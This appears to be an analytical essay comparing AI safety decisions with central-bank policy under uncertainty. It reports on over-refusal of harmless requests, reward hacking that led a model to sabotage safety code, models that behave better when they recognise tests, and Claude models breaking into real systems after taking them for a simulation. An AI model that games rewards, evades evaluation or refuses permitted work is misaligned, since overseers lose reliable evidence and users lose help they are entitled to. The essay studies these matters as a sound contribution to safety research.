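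In early experiments reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues scored a language model's answers with a group of reward models, taking either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A much larger reward model stood in for true human preferences, so that they could measure when training went wrong. When the language model generated many answers and kept the best, both methods almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the larger model's score by up to 70 per cent. When the language model learned from the scores through reinforcement learning, both methods always reduced overoptimisation but did not always remove it.

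The experiment used a reward model as the stand-in for human preferences, so it could not detect errors common to all reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found such errors. Groups of reward models did better than single ones, and better still when their members had differed since the first stage of training rather than only in the final stage. But some reward hacking remained because every model in the group made similar mistakes.

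Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources these groups need. *Scalable Ensembling* gave several reward models a common base and separate final layers. In initial experiments, this worked as well as a full group and needed less time and memory. But sharing a base is risky if shared errors are the main problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which groups whose members differed by small trained additions resisted reward hacking better than groups that differed only in their final layers. *UMM-RM* itself trains specialised parts within one reward model and then merges them, because running many parts takes a lot of computation. Merging reduces that computation but cannot correct a mistake that all the parts make.

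Reward hacking also looks more dangerous than it did in 2023. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. When asked to work on code for safety research, the model sabotaged it about 12 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it to do that. The loss from an answer like C may therefore be much larger than the loss from one bad answer.

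### A cautious bound on harm

A developer can apply the same caution to an AI system's actions while it is running. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) considers a system that keeps a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. The system has to limit the chance of harm without knowing which theory is true.

Misleading data can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the system lists every theory whose probability is above a cut-off slightly lower than this threshold, the true theory stays on the list with a probability of at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the true chance of harm is no greater than the highest chance that any listed theory gives.

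Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 0.2 and δ is 0.05, which puts the cut-off just under 0.01. An invented action has these prospects:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.08 | 2% |
| Third | 0.02 | 30% |

The average chance of harm is 0.85 per cent, but the cautious bound is 30 per cent, so a system that refuses any action with a bound above 1 per cent would refuse this one. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that does not drop any theory. It is the largest product of a theory's probability and the chance of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the true theory's starting probability. In this example, it is 60 per cent.

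The bound partly answers Savage's complaint that minimax ignores evidence, because it falls from 30 to 2 per cent once data push the third theory below the cut-off. But the guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list and the developer knows a minimum for its starting probability. If there are a million equally likely theories, the cut-off is 5 in 100 million. Theories then stay on the list until the evidence against them is very strong, and the system refuses anything that would be dangerous if one far-fetched theory were true.

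### What refusals cost

Developers can measure this kind of overcaution by counting how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues asked models questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9.

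More targeted protection has since weakened this trade-off. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while raising refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7 per cent. A version that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests and needed far less computing power. Similarly, in Tetlow and von zur Muehlen's simulation, doubting the right coefficients worked much better than doubting everything.

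These figures are averages over all users. Most people never ask about pathogens, so a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent overall could still mean frequent refusals for a virologist. A developer that wants to know how much its caution hinders users has to measure the effect on those whose questions are likely to be refused.

### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these classifiers and tighter security for the model itself. Its framework required such measures for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but had not established that it could. In July OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as highly capable in biology and applied the matching safeguards.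 It did not have definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Neither company described this as minimax, but a small calculation shows why the choice of criterion hardly mattered. Suppose a capable model leads to an expected loss of 100 without safeguards and 10 with them, and the safeguards add a loss of 1 whether or not the model is capable. Minimax favours the safeguards because the worst-case loss is 11 with them and 100 without them. Minimising expected loss also favours them if the probability that the model is capable exceeds 1.1 per cent. If the safeguards added a loss of 20 instead, because they blocked a good deal of legitimate research, that threshold would rise to 22 per cent. Safeguards that add little loss are therefore worth adopting well before the evidence is conclusive.

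The same reasoning does not settle whether to release the model at all. If the developer considers only scenarios in which release does harm, withholding the model has the smallest worst-case loss. In 2020, New Zealand's committee similarly considered no scenario in which its stimulus was too large. A fair comparison has to include what people lose if a useful model is withheld.

Anthropic has not published a total for what the safeguards cost. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists them among decisions that were commercially very costly, in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The company also applied them incompletely from the first deployment in May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the example, if safeguards cover only nine tenths of the danger, the expected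 loss with a capable model rises from 11 to 20. The uncovered tenth accounts for half of that loss, but the safeguards are still worth having.

### What supports a finding of low risk

Anthropic now publishes regular assessments of the risk of catastrophe from its models. In August 2026 it raised its risk rating from very low to low for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviews these assessments and has mostly agreed with the ratings but objected to the arguments for them, so its reviews are a good guide to which assumptions matter.

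The most important assumption is that the models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed for METR that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capability, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Limited capability had also helped persuade METR that the risk was low a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A finding that depends on limited capability may not hold for the next model, even if nothing else has changed.

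Another assumption is that serious misalignment would already have shown itself. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident is weak evidence about rare events. If such a model caused one major incident a year on average, there would still be a 91 per cent chance of seeing none in the first five weeks. A central bank that has never seen its credibility collapse has the same difficulty judging how likely a collapse is.

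The third assumption is that the separate arguments don't all fail together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this on four weaker claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the models' own training, and tests of the models themselves. Two of them support only a rating of "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each argument has a 30 per cent chance of missing such a problem. If the errors are independent, all four miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance of a shared fault that makes all four fail, the figure rises to almost 11 per cent. Models' ability to recognise tests could be such a fault, because experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests.

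Reviews of a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research, have followed a similar course. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's rating of this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

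None of this shows that the ratings were wrong. A more useful report would give a rating for each important assumption and state how the overall rating would change if that assumption failed. Norges Bank did something similar when it published a separate interest rate path for each of its criteria.

### Promises a developer can revise

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out what it will do if its models become dangerous. Outsiders have to judge whether the company will keep to the framework when doing so is expensive. Like a central bank, the company is most tempted to reconsider its promise when the promise matters.

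The critic Nathan Calvin complained in October 2026 that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The ECB's experience in 2021 gives this defence some support, since a promise based on a faulty forecast can do harm. But the ECB's guidance failed because it protected against only one danger. A promise to stop if assurance is lacking is already conditional, like the rules for responding to events that Woodford and others recommend.

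Amodei's argument is stronger if a company that stopped alone would merely hand the lead to less careful ones. OpenAI had allowed for this in its framework in April 2025, saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is more honest than a promise the company would later break, but it makes the company's commitment depend on how its least careful rival behaves. Public rules or agreed limits might correct this weakness.

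How much a revision reduces outsiders' trust in a developer depends on how and when the developer makes it. Suppose outsiders put the chance that a developer is reliable at 80 per cent. If reliable developers revise their frameworks 30 per cent of the time, when they learn something new, and unreliable ones do so 90 per cent of the time, a revision lowers that chance to 57 per cent. A developer can limit the fall by revising a rule well before it applies and publishing the evidence for the change, because an unreliable company would find this harder to imitate. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for AI research and biological weapons. Even if the new thresholds are better, an outsider who reads that the models may have crossed one of them will wonder why Anthropic changed them when it did.

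A company can restore some trust by making sacrifices for safety. Amodei points to Anthropic's support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, and to its biological safeguards. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after that year's incidents. So a company may slow down without a binding promise, just as a central bank with discretion may still fight inflation. But the company's rivals cannot count on it to do so.

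Outsiders also need to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Without that evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence as they can.

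### Models that suspect a test

The comparison with central banking is weakest when it comes to testing. Households and firms respond to interest rates, and even to forecasts, but measuring inflation does not change it. AI models can notice signs of a test and may behave better when they do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of both tests and real use. When shown one of each, the best model correctly identified the test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

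Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases and in 5 per cent of tests it classifies as real use, but never when it classifies a case as a possible test. If it classifies 90 per cent of tests as possible tests, the developer will see misbehaviour in only 0.5 per cent of all tests. Running ten times as many tests will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about a tenth of the real rate. Hansen and Sargent's detection error probabilities don't help, because they assume that the observations come from the process the statistician is studying.

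METR's main disagreement in March 2026 was over this point. It thought awareness of testing might have weakened Anthropic's alignment results. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations. Training can make the problem worse. Cotra observes that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has good aims or has learned to pass the tests.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that behaves well only when it believes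 the consequences are real can therefore do harm when it wrongly believes it is in a test.

Records of ordinary use avoid part of the problem, because the developer doesn't have to invent a convincing situation. After the incidents, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 cybersecurity records and missed one of the four cases. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests outside cybersecurity, and found all four cases and no others as severe. But those records came mainly from training and testing, so they are weak evidence of how often the models misbehave for ordinary users.

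## What AI regulators can use: limits, delay and learning

A regulator has to set rules for every developer, but usually knows less about their systems than they do. One of its hardest decisions is whether to allow a new system now or make the developer wait. Whether minimax favours waiting, as it seems to, depends on which possibilities the regulator considers.

### Release or wait

Suppose a regulator is deciding about one AI system, with these invented payoffs (higher is better):

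| Decision | System is harmless | System is harmful | Delay helps a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −100 | −20 |
| Wait | 8 | −5 | −120 |

If the list includes only the first two columns, waiting is the minimax choice, because its worst payoff is −5 and the worst payoff from release is −100. Waiting also has the higher expected payoff unless the chance of harm is below about 2 per cent, because it gives up 2 if the system is harmless and saves 95 if it is harmful.

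In the third column, a less careful developer takes the lead during the delay and releases something worse. The worst payoff is now −100 for release and −120 for waiting, so minimax favours release. Minimax regret also favours release, but narrowly, because the largest regret is 95 for release and 100 for waiting. Expected payoff depends on how likely each danger is. If the chance of harm is 10 per cent, release is better once the probability of the careless-rival case exceeds about 8 per cent.

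The result is fragile, because both minimax rules favour waiting again if waiting loses 90 in the third case instead of 120. A developer that wants to release has an incentive to put the careless rival on the list and exaggerate its danger, and a critic has an incentive to leave it off. Calling either decision "precautionary" doesn't settle the choice until the two sides have argued about whether that case belongs on the list and how large its losses would be.

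### What a regulator learns by waiting

The table also treats waiting as a single choice, even though the main reason to wait is to learn more. Economists have disagreed about whether waiting achieves this.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology that speeds up growth in every sector that adopts it but may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

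A small example explains this last, counterintuitive result. A sector gains 1 by adopting a technology this year, when the technology's productivity is 1. There is a 5 per cent chance that the technology proves harmful next year, when the sector depends on it and cannot drop it. The damage would then be 15 times the technology's productivity next year. If productivity grows by 20 per cent, the expected damage is 0.05 × 15 × 1.2 = 0.9, and adopting now is worthwhile. If it grows by 50 per cent, the expected damage is about 1.13, and the sector should wait. Waiting loses only this year's gain, because the sector can adopt the improved technology next year if the danger has gone away.

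A sector where the damage is only 5 times productivity should adopt at once in either case. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, because the right time to adopt differs between sectors. Quartz reports that they suggest combining a tax with rules that confine the technology to low-risk sectors at first.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite advice by changing one assumption, so that people discover harms only by using AI. Under that assumption, a regulator who delays adoption for a year learns nothing and faces the same decision again, while earlier adoption brings the benefits and reveals the harms sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and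 the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a system helps a novice make a pathogen, and learning that from actual use would be too dangerous. But regulators can learn what AI tutors do to a generation of schoolchildren only once the tutors are in use. The two papers also differ less on the order of adoption than on its speed. In the example, the low-damage sector should go first under either assumption, and if harms appear only in use, the other sectors need its experience to decide whether to follow.

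In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans says that the consequences of AI are likely to be difficult to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Suppose a limited trial yields 9 if the system is harmless, −15 if it is harmful and −50 in the careless-rival case. The trial then beats both of the original decisions under minimax and minimax regret. Without the careless-rival case, it has the highest expected payoff if the chance of harm is between about 1 and 9 per cent. But these figures hold only if the harm shows up in the trial and stays small. A harmful system would pass the trial if it behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, or if its harm appeared only when millions of people used it.

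### When only the lab learns

In Gans's model and in Acemoglu and Lensman's, the regulator learns what everyone else learns. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops that assumption and is the closest paper in this literature to robust control. In its model, a lab develops a technology in steps it cannot undo and learns privately whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The regulator starts with the same beliefs as the lab but does not know what the lab will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything at all. At any given level of confidence, the lab wants to go further than the regulator would like.

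The regulator can make the lab pay an amount that depends on how far it goes, but not on what it finds. An imaginary opponent then chooses how the lab learns, so as to do the regulator the most harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the payment schedule with the best guarantee:

guarantee = the regulator's lowest expected payoff over every way the lab might learn

The solution is for the regulator to charge a fixed fee for taking part, charge nothing more as development proceeds, and set a hard limit. The fee is the most the lab would pay if it expected to learn nothing. Information can only make taking part more attractive, so the lab will still join. Up to the limit, the regulator leaves the lab alone because it can completely trust the lab's decision to stop. If the lab is worried enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want to stop too. The regulator can't trust a decision to continue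 in the same way, so it uses the limit to protect against the lab continuing for too long.

Suppose each further stage of development will eventually bring both the lab and society 10 if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, each stage will cost society 100, of which the lab bears 20. The lab can expect to gain from another stage if the technology is at least 67 per cent likely to be safe, but society can expect to gain only if that probability is above 91 per cent. The lab starts out 70 per cent confident that the technology is safe. If the technology is harmful, each stage has a 10 per cent chance of producing a warning. Each stage without a warning makes the lab more confident, but its confidence passes society's threshold only after 14 such stages. Society's expected payoff from each of those 14 stages is negative, starting at −23.

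Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". They show that under many other schemes, including a tax proportional to the amount of development, the worst case has this form and the regulator's losses can be unlimited. Weak optimism is also a plausible way to learn about dangers that come as rare disasters, since people grow more confident simply because no disaster has happened yet.

| Paper | Who learns about the harm | How | Recommended policy |
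|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | everyone | as time passes | slow adoption at first, with different rules for different sectors |
| Gans | everyone | by using the technology | earlier adoption |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | the lab alone | in ways the regulator can't foresee | free development up to a hard limit |

The first two papers are about using a technology and the third is about developing it, so a government could follow more than one. Their advice conflicts on the early stages, where Acemoglu and Lensman want a slow start, while Koh and Sanguanmoo would leave the lab free until it reaches the limit. The case for learning by doing is weaker if most of what is learned stays inside the company.

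The hard limit can change over time. If the regulator also learns, the best policy is to adjust the limit as the regulator becomes more or less confident of safety, whatever the lab believes. This makes the regulator's own expertise and its access to the lab valuable. METR saw evidence about Anthropic's research that it could not publish, and a regulator with similar access could adjust a limit without making the evidence public.

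The model's main weakness for this purpose is that it has only one lab and one regulator. Without a careless rival in the model, a strict limit can never help a worse lab. The opponent can choose how the lab learns but cannot add the third column.

### Thresholds in law

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies may test new products under supervision before the usual rules apply. They report that regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had sandboxes for financial technology by 2020. Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

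For the most capable systems, though, lawmakers have relied more on thresholds of computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of all general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document their models. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the European Commission could fine developers for breaking them from August 2026. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

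These thresholds trigger duties but do not stop development. That is sensible for such a crude measure, because a company caught by mistake faces extra paperwork and testing, not a cancelled product. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that such laws mostly assume developers make AI more capable by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Both laws do count computing power used in later stages of training, but not what a model uses when it answers.

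More efficient training weakens the thresholds further. If a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, and the requirement halves every year, developers will be able to train it without reaching the European threshold in a little over two years. Meanwhile, the threshold will catch more and more ordinary models. The Commission can change the figure, but it has to notice the problem in time.

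A threshold based on what a system can do avoids this, at least in principle. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, notes that rules of the form "if a model can do this, the developer must do that" suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress. Someone who thinks a dangerous ability is decades away can accept a rule that applies only when the ability appears. But such rules need accurate tests, and testing is falling behind. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year, so if a regulator takes a year to revise a threshold, the systems it had in mind will no longer matter much.

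The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio whose second edition appeared in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they adopt early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. The report does not recommend particular policies. The three economic papers suggest a way to ease the dilemma by asking what evidence a delay would produce and who would see it. A six-month delay is worth much more if outside testers examine the system during that time.

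### Agreed limits on capability

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

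This is roughly Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit. It is also meant to remove the third column of the release-or-wait table, because cautious companies would no longer fall behind if everyone accepted the same limits. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. A model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. The average of −log(probability given to the piece that actually came next) is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better prediction. This measure is closely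 related to the one that Hansen and Sargent use:

log-perplexity = unavoidable unpredictability of the text + relative entropy of the text from the model

A better model reduces only the second part. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what those abilities will be. The limit would therefore work like unstructured uncertainty, guarding against dangers that nobody can specify. It has the same drawback, which is that it measures distance instead of harm.

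A limit on loss also has problems. Manheim points out that companies cut text into pieces differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If the first company cuts the passage into 100 pieces, its model's loss is 0.70 per piece. If the second cuts it into 130, its model's loss is 0.54 per piece, and the model seems well past a limit that the first has only reached. Measuring loss per character on an agreed text would fix this.

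Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and carry out tasks. For example, a company could leave material similar to the test text out of pretraining and teach it afterwards, so that its measured loss stayed high while the finished model became just as capable.

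OpenAI's figures support him on the first point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years, including the move to reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved on an index of capabilities about 52 per cent as fast as the best models (range 35 to 75 per cent). If that also held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit (range 16 to 34). The delay would probably be shorter, because companies unable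 to improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. The relation between perplexity and capability is likely to break down once regulators base a limit on it, as the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment did in the 1970s.

The measure could still be useful. A delay of several months could be valuable if people used it to improve monitoring, and Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". A limit that combined loss, total training computation and tests of the finished system would be harder to game than any one of them. The lack of an outside checker is a more serious problem. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in September to voluntary standards with independent audits, and that the president planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.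 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". An agreed limit with no outside judge would leave each company to decide whether its own safeguards were good enough, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the regulator can't trust the lab's decision to continue.

### Where interest rates are a poor guide

A central bank can usually undo a mistake, as the ECB did when it reversed its 2011 rate increases, but an AI developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the regulator in the first table could withdraw a harmful system quickly enough to limit the loss to 10, release would have the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of harm was below 29 per cent, instead of 2 per cent. Regulators could therefore allow more releases if they first made sure that they could withdraw a system, for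 instance by requiring developers to keep it on their own servers during its first months.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to act sooner, if waiting would let a careless rival gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

Central banks also broadly agree that they want low and stable inflation without needless unemployment. There is no such agreement about what matters in AI. If the loss from a harmful system is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for release falls from a 2 per cent chance of harm to 0.2 per cent. If waiting yields only 5 when the system is harmless, because patients go without better drugs, the threshold rises from 2 to 5 per cent. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares types of regulation when people are uncertain about the risks and also disagree about them, and concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to manage them well.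 Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimates of extreme AI risk differ by a factor of about 100. Estimates that far apart can easily fall on both sides of any of these thresholds, so regulators who minimised expected loss could still reach opposite decisions.

Regulators will not soon learn from experience how likely an AI release is to cause a catastrophe. Economists judge an interest rate rule by its average performance over many years, but AI regulators would need many releases to make a similar judgement. After 30 releases without a catastrophe, the chance of one at each release could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Bringing that upper limit below 2 per cent would take about 150 such releases in total. This calculation also assumes that all systems are equally dangerous, although each new one is more capable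 than the last.

Finally, a central bank sets its interest rate for its own economy, and a reckless neighbour does it limited harm. An AI regulator's decision depends on what other governments will do, and vice versa. Suppose two countries each put the chance of harm at 10 per cent and the chance that the other will be careless at 15 per cent. Both will prefer to release the system, confirming each other's fears. If an agreement that both could verify lowered the chance of carelessness to 5 per cent, both would prefer to wait, even though they had learned nothing new about the system.
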